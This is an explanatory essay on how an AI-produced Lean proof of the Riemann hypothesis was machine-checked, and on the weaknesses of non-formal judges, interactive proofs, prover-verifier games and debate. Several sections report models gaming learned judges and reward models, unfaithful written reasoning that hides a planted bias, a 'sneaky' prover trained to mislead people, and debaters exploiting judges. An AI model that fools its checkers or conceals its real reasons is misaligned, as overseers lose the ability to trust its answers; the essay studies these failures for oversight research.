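Acceptance by the Lean 4.33.1 kernel alone would have left some room for doubt. Alpöge's library uses that version, which came out before Lean's developers fixed several kernel bugs in September. Some of the code also uses tactics that skip the checks that usually run before the kernel's, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had done.

Sutherland's log for 20 November records these results, with times in UTC:

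| Checker | What it read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 modules by about 18:17 |
| nanoda | Export | Accepted at 19:05, after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations at 21:19, after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all modules by about 21:55, five of them on a second attempt |
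| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36 | Export | Declined |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | Export | Still running at 22:05 |

The five modules that needed a second attempt contain long calculations that exceeded lean4lean's default step limit. They passed once Sutherland raised it.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron supplied with Lean declined the proof because they didn't yet support a kind of data type it uses, in which a value can contain a function that returns more values of the same type. The newest con-leche supported it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-ron also accepted the proof. The version of lean4lean supplied with Lean 4.36 could not read the older files.

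Lean's own kernels were slow because each runs on a single thread. Maier reports that by the morning of 22 November they had not finished checking the full export, and the last stage of `comparator` had not finished either. Buzzard had said he was waiting for that run. But the communities' statement, published on 21 November, lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the statement refers to the kernel's check of the compiled modules. The discrepancy makes little difference to the case for the proof, because Lean's kernel had accepted every module by then and several independent checkers had accepted the whole export.

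Both Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the company's AI helped check a proof that its AI had found. Anyone with a large computer can repeat the checks, so outsiders don't have to take the reports on trust. The export is a 7.7-gigabyte download, and running con-leche on it takes about 50 gigabytes of memory.

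### Why the export is inert

The unpacked export takes up 61.6 gigabytes and lists every definition, theorem and proof term in the library as plain data. A checker doesn't need the tactics and other programs that produced the proof, so it reads the file without running any of Alpöge's or Claude's code.

The kernel does carry out calculations described in the proof, but these are calculations in Lean's logic. Proof terms have no instruction for opening a file or changing the checker's memory.

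Lean's compiled files give weaker protection. Lean loads them straight into memory without parsing them, so an attacker could build a damaged file that corrupts the program reading it. For this reason, `comparator` avoids loading them. In Sutherland's checks, nanoda and con-leche had the full protection of the export, but the module-by-module checks by Lean's kernel and lean4lean did not.

Hostile code could still interfere with the export while it is being written, but that wouldn't help an attacker much. A sound checker will reject the changed file unless it contains a valid proof, in which case the theorem is true anyway.

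An attacker's only remaining option is a proof term that triggers a bug in the checker. Using several checkers helps guard against such a term, and one of them is con-leche, for which Breitner had supplied a soundness proof.

### The short version

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 modules and is more than 200 times shorter than the original. An edition meant for readers has about 300,000 lines.

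Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the original on 21 November by compiling it, listing its axioms, and running it through Lean's kernel and nanoda. Rubinstein then tested the compact edition more strictly with `comparator`, which matched the edition's five theorems with the challenge and passed the proof to six kernels, including the two that had been slow on the original. All six accepted it in a run that took five hours. Waterloo's computers don't allow the sandbox that `comparator` normally uses, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result on two other machines.

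Nobody had to show that the short proof follows the same reasoning as the long one, because the checkers evaluated it from scratch. The statements are worded identically, but the two versions use different releases of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland notes that Sutherland found changes in some lower-level definitions between the releases, and that nobody had formally checked that the two sets of statements are equivalent. This hardly matters for the claim that the Riemann hypothesis is true, since each version has its own proof from its own copy of Mathlib.

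### Valid before anyone could explain it

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof on the afternoon of 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's build finished. According to Maier, the next morning still nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two fairly standard deductions from it. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain sums over primes, on stretches of the number line as far out as one likes. The first deduction is that the zeta function has no zero with real part greater than ½, because such a zero would eventually make the sums exceed that limit. The second uses a symmetry of the function, which pairs each nontrivial zero with real part less than ½ with one whose real part is greater than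 ½, so every nontrivial zero must have real part exactly ½.

Lean accepted the deductions separately, with the estimate as an assumption, so readers could be sure that all the difficulty lay in the estimate. Rubinstein's draft guide, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, tries to explain the estimate in traditional terms. The guide reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. A reader of the guide alone would have to regard the Riemann hypothesis as unproved, even though the Lean proof had already established it.

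De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that AI's output so far does not qualify. One can adopt that definition and still accept that the hypothesis is true. The thousands of published results that assume it no longer depend on a conjecture, whether or not anybody understands why the hypothesis holds. But mathematicians will have to understand the argument to tell whether its method would work for other L-functions, because the check does not show that.

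On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it for human readers, without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Readers could follow and criticise the proof's ideas, but months of expert reading had not settled whether it was valid.

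Mathematicians understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem long before it was formally checked. Anthropic's formalisation follows a published account from 1995, and according to Xena, Buzzard was 99.9% confident in the theorem before the check. Buzzard therefore thought the formalisation taught mathematicians essentially nothing about the theorem, though it showed that AI could turn thousands of pages of existing literature into Lean. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, had no accepted proof before November, so nearly all the evidence that Alpöge's argument was valid came from the checkers.

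## Reasoning that no sound checker covers

Language models do most of their reasoning in ordinary language. They review contracts, interpret test results and compare suppliers, and no formal system covers such arguments. These arguments have to be checked by tests, human readers or other models, all of which sometimes accept a wrong answer. How much an accepted answer can be trusted therefore depends again on the prover that produced it.

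Suppose that each candidate answer is right with probability p, and that the judge accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, where f is the false-acceptance rate. Of all candidates, a share p are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

> p / (p + (1 − p)f)

A sound proof checker has f = 0, so the formula gives 100% for any prover that ever succeeds. With f = 1%, the result depends heavily on p:

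| Chance that a candidate is right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

In the last row, the 100,000 candidates include 100 right answers and 99,900 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 999 of the wrong ones. To bring the share of accepted answers that are right back up to 99%, the judge could accept only about one in 100,000 wrong answers.

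If a checker has an independent 1% chance of accepting each wrong answer, a prover that submits 100 wrong answers to a question gets at least one accepted with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

### Trying again until something passes

*Resampling*, which means generating answers until one passes, is an easy way to improve a model's results. The only drawback of extra tries with a sound checker is the computing time, but they can make the results worse when the judge is imperfect.

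In an example with 100 problems and a judge that accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%), the model is right half the time on 50 problems and never right on the other 50. After ten tries per problem, the model has about 49 right answers accepted and 5 wrong ones. Ninety more tries per problem add almost no right answers, because the easy problems already have accepted answers, but they add about 27 wrong answers on the hard problems. The share of accepted answers that are right drops from 90% to 61%.

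Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem in programming. They accepted programs that passed the limited set of tests that comes with HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were right. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries, because GPT-4o's first attempts were right more often than the weak models' accepted programs. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten, and it could be zero for weak models when the penalty was high.

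*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for this ceiling that also allows for judges that reject some right answers. Measured difficulty varies as much as in the example of the 100 problems. An older Llama model solved problems from a mathematics collection 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never found a right answer for about a third of the problems.

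With thousands of tries, the model produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but picking the most common answer got only about 43% right. A formal proof checker would have identified a right answer wherever there was a valid proof of one.

### Why the false-acceptance rate does not stay fixed

The value of f depends on both the judge and the wrong answers it receives, but the formula accounts only for the judge. Training that rewards accepted answers increases the share of wrong answers that the judge misses, just as it can increase exploits of a bug in a formal checker. If 1% of a model's wrong answers are plausible enough to fool the judge before training, f starts at 1%. As training removes the obvious mistakes, f approaches 100% for the same judge.

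A programmer can repair a formal checker by making it follow the rules of its formal system again, but there is no such specification for repairing a judge of ordinary language.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) demonstrates the effect in a very small setting, where the task is to guess a hidden program made of four simple arithmetic steps. One judge runs each candidate program and counts how many test cases it gets right. The other is a simple statistical model trained to predict this score from the candidate's text. Each judge selects the candidate it scores highest from a pool. As the pool grew to 2,048 candidates, the selections of the judge that ran the code improved from 8% to 83% of test cases correct. The learned judge's selections improved until the pool held about 512 candidates and then fell to 10%, while the scores it gave them kept rising.

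The candidates in this experiment were random programs, none designed to fool the judge. Choosing the highest-scoring program from a large enough pool was enough to find the judge's mistakes. In another experiment, Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed learned judge. The judge's scores rose while the true score fell by 90%.

The false-acceptance rate can also rise because the prover improves. Iyengar reports that HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so a short list of tests misses them.

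This is consistent with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weak models' accepted programs were wrong more often. They measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and f = 31%, about 97% of its accepted programs are right. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and f = 1.5%, about 88% are. The strong model is still the better choice, but its remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

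### Models as judges

Iyengar also analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A model picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if a prover is right 10% of the time, only about 17% of its accepted answers are right. The models are no longer current, and newer ones may do much better.

On these problems, taking a majority vote over nine calls slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, to 53%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly confirmed the shared mistake. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

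Judging a proof in ordinary language is harder than judging a final answer, because the argument can be wrong even when the conclusion is right. To measure how well models judge proofs, researchers need proofs that experts have already graded. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) supplies a large set of model-written proofs that human judges labelled as correct or incorrect, with written reasons. The judges marked fewer than 3% as uncertain, which suggests that experts can decide most such cases, though they are slow and expensive.

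*RefGrader* (2025) tested models that read a proof once, list its errors and score it from 0 to 7. The models tended to give weak and partly correct proofs too many points, which is more dangerous in a judge than giving too few. Giving the grader several reference solutions and splitting the work into steps made the grades substantially more accurate.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, added a harder test that used both expert-graded solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and wrong proofs that a model had repeatedly criticised and revised to make them look convincing. Their grader's agreement with the experts was 26.4% higher than the previous best grader's, on a measure that penalises large disagreements more heavily, and its grading error was 14% lower. These are relative gains in scoring, so they can't be used as values of f in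 the formula.

Other judges are *reward models*, networks trained to score answers. An outcome reward model scores the answer as a whole, while a process reward model scores each step. Reddy and Karmakar summarise research up to 2024, which found that scoring each step works better on hard mathematics, partly because it can penalise a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

Scoring by steps can reject many correct arguments. If a step scorer wrongly flags 1% of good steps, and one flag is enough to reject an argument, it rejects about 40% of correct arguments with 50 steps. Setting the scorer to flag fewer steps reduces these rejections but lets more faulty steps through.

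Users must also choose a pass mark for the score, and the right mark depends on the prover. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on answers by a larger and a smaller Llama model. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller one's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed. Users would have to repeat this adjustment whenever the prover changes, using answers they already know to be right or wrong.

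### Whether written reasoning reflects how the answer arose

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews evidence against reading this chain as a record of how the model decided. Research on explanations distinguishes *plausibility* (whether an explanation convinces readers) from *faithfulness* (whether it describes what produced the answer), and an explanation can have either without the other.

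Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted a bias in the prompt, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. Their written reasoning defended the choice with arguments about the question and did not mention the pattern. Someone who read only the reasoning would not have discovered why the model chose (A).

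Explanations can also make human judges worse. In a 2024 fact-checking study that Zhang and colleagues describe, a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

How much it matters whether a model's reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer depends on what the reader wants to know. A Lean proof need not describe how the prover found it, because the kernel checks the steps themselves. Ordinary reasoning need not either, to the extent that a reader can check each step against something other than the model's word. But a reader who wants to find out whether the model has a hidden motive or relied on forbidden information needs the reasoning to be faithful, and checking that the steps are valid does not establish this.

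### Interactive proofs

*Interactive proofs*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, fall between formal proofs and fallible judges. A verifier with limited computing power sends random questions to a powerful, untrusted prover. As with a proof checker, soundness holds against every prover, but only up to a small probability of error that the verifier can set.

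Carlson (2021) retells a textbook example in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*. A colour-blind verifier holds two wallets that look the same to her. The prover says one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them.

A prover who can see the colours always answers correctly if they differ. If they are the same, the prover can only guess and is right half the time, however clever it is. If a false claim passes one round with probability at most e, it passes k independent rounds with probability at most e^k. Here e is ½, so a false claim passes 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

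That figure is the false-acceptance rate f in the formula, not the probability that an accepted claim is false. If only one claim in a thousand is true, about 99.9% of the claims accepted after 20 rounds are true. A prover that can try a million times still has about a 60% chance of getting a false claim through. Using 40 rounds reduces this to about one in a million. Asking a learned judge again does not reduce its error like this, because it often repeats the same mistake.

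The coin tosses have to be secret and unpredictable, because a prover that knew them in advance could pass every round without seeing any colours. For the same reason, a recording of the session would not convince anybody else, since the two parties could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. A formal proof doesn't depend on secret coin tosses, and anyone can check a copy of it.

A more useful protocol, due to Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B. The prover supplies a matrix C and claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, while computing A × B the ordinary way takes a billion.

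If C is wrong, the test detects it at least half the time. C × r is the sum of a random selection of C's columns. If column 7 is wrong, we can group the possible selections into pairs that differ only in whether they include it. The error cannot cancel out in both members of a pair, so at least half of all selections expose it. This holds however the prover computed C.

Random checks work less well when few of them would reveal an error. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who checks a conference schedule by testing one randomly chosen requirement at a time, such as that no speaker has two talks at once. If the schedule violates only one of 200 requirements, each check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. Finding it with 99% probability would take 919 random checks, so the organiser would do better to check all 200 requirements in order. Efficient interactive proofs arrange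 the questions so that a single false detail affects a large share of the possible checks, as a wrong column does in Freivalds' test.

A proof assistant can check the mathematics behind such protocols. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) did this in Isabelle for one of the best-known interactive proofs. Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes an astronomical amount of time.

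These guarantees assume the verifier does every check correctly, so Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to human verifiers who make mistakes. Extra checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a person wrongly fails a true claim in 2% of checks, the claim passes all 50 checks only 36% of the time.

When a language model asks the questions, nobody can prove a bound on e. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one model question another over several rounds and states the usual exponential bound, which holds only if each round has a real chance of exposing a false claim. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the answers the questioning model accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected, because it knew too little about the subjects. In two tests by Zhang and colleagues, the prover was made to defend wrong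 answers, and the questioning model rejected most of them. These results apply only to the provers tested, and another prover might fool the questioning model more often.

### Self-proving models

A model can learn to take part in a real interactive proof. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call a model *self-proving* if it usually gives a correct answer and convinces a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is correct.

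A small network was trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor is greater than 6. The probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is therefore zero, whatever pair the network gives.

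The best version of the network gave the right answer for 98.6% of inputs and a valid proof for 96.0%. A user who accepts only answers with a valid proof will therefore never accept a wrong one, though they will reject a few that are right. An ordinary network of the same size was right 99.8% of the time, but its user could not tell which answers were wrong.

The soundness theorem here covers every network and every input, but whether a network will learn to produce proofs is an empirical question. Amit and colleagues prove that one training method succeeds, but only under a convexity assumption that real neural networks generally don't satisfy. Somebody also has to write a sound verifier for each task, which is possible for common divisors but not for legal advice.

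### Prover-verifier games

In a *prover-verifier game*, the verifier is a network too, so nobody has to write one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) trained language models on school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model alternated between a helpful role, which rewarded correct solutions that convinced the small model, and a sneaky role, which rewarded incorrect solutions that convinced it. The small model then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

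Kirchner and colleagues' theorem concerns the game's equilibrium, in which the verifier has chosen the best strategy given that the provers will respond as well as they can. If the provers may use any function, such an equilibrium exists exactly when the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and no prover can fool it. Real networks cannot represent every function, and no one has shown that training reaches the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested the verifier only against a limited range of attacks.

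Within that range, the verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. People with little time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, though the training did not aim for this. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be right, a loss known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easy to check. It proves a similar theorem about the equilibrium, but whether training reaches that equilibrium is again an empirical question.

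### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 for questions that are too hard for a human judge. Two models defend opposite answers, and each attacks the other's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the calculation, the critic disputes one line of the trace, and they continue until they disagree about a single fact, such as which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

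The original theorem is that a judge with little computing power can settle very hard questions by judging a debate, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The theorem still holds when some steps depend on human judgement, which ordinary interactive proofs cannot handle in general. Real models have limited computing power, which creates the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can present a thousand-step argument with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong.

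*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater with modest computing power can beat an opponent with unlimited power, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove this requirement by changing the rules. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. To win, the prover must show that an estimate is too high or too low. If the prover hides a flaw so well that it cannot find the flaw itself, it cannot reliably show that an estimate is wrong, so the estimator wins on average.

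By the theorem, an honest estimator can win on average against any false argument with about as much computation as the prover uses. An honest prover can win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. The protocol therefore rejects some correct but unstable arguments. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem false as stated. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

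Debate relies on the empirical hope that training will produce debaters who play well and judges who decide small questions correctly. Experiments without training give mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming tasks and visual puzzles, a second criticised the solution and a weaker third judged it. In three of five combinations of models, the critic reduced the judge's false-acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, debate made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

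Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used two-answer questions about little-known technologies and chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, human judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Hearing only one side did not help them. Guessing would have given 50%, so these judges were still far from reliable after a debate. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance.

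Training puts more pressure on the judge than these experiments did. Carro and colleagues mention two training studies from 2026. In one, debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, models trained through debate exploited their reward less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They look for protocols that need only one prover even when the task depends on human judgements. Earlier work had shown that no such protocol can work for every task, because in some tasks the result depends on every judgement being right, so the verifier must check them all.

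Random spot checks can catch a cheating prover if the task's result would stay the same when a small share of the judgements changed. If a result rests on 10,000 judgements and could change only if more than 5% of them were wrong, a cheating prover must falsify more than 500. Checking 100 judgements at random would miss all of these less than 0.6% of the time. The full protocol also has to make sure that the prover asked the right questions. This guarantee is a theorem, but it is an assumption that a real task tolerates errors in this way. Approving a long contract may not, because one wrong clause can ruin it.

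### Claims about the world

Even a perfect verifier with unlimited time could not settle an empirical claim by checking an argument. Kang and Kim explain that the rules of a formal system determine whether a text is a proof, but whether a probability or a measurement is right depends on the world. A check can show that a value follows from the recorded data, but not that the data represent the world correctly.

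Suppose a model reads a report on 40 test fields and concludes that a new fertiliser raises wheat yields by 8%. Code can recompute the 8% from the table of harvests, and a proof assistant can verify the theorem behind the statistical test. Neither check establishes that the workers weighed the grain correctly, or that the 40 fields resemble those of the farmers who will buy the fertiliser.

Splitting an argument into small claims makes it easier to find the parts that can be checked this way. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that break a text into single facts and look each one up in a trusted source. But the source may be wrong, and an argument made of true facts can still be bad. They cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some faulty arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

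Translating an argument into a formal language removes the doubt about its reasoning, but the translation may be wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) only partly formalizes a mathematical proof, restructuring it so that a model can check it more easily. The method found errors in research papers better than its baseline did, but a language model still judges the steps, and in the evaluation another model decided whether the reported errors matched the real ones. Reddy and Karmakar consider it an unsolved problem to translate empirical claims, such as the claim that a certain protein is a promising drug target.

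They propose that models state their reasoning as predictions, which are then scored against what happens. In their training experiment, a fixed learned judge performed very badly, but a copy regularly updated with real results for 10% of the cases preserved about six times as much of the true score. Those results came from running short programs, which takes a fraction of a second. The fertiliser's next result would take a growing season, during which a model can produce many plausible arguments about it.
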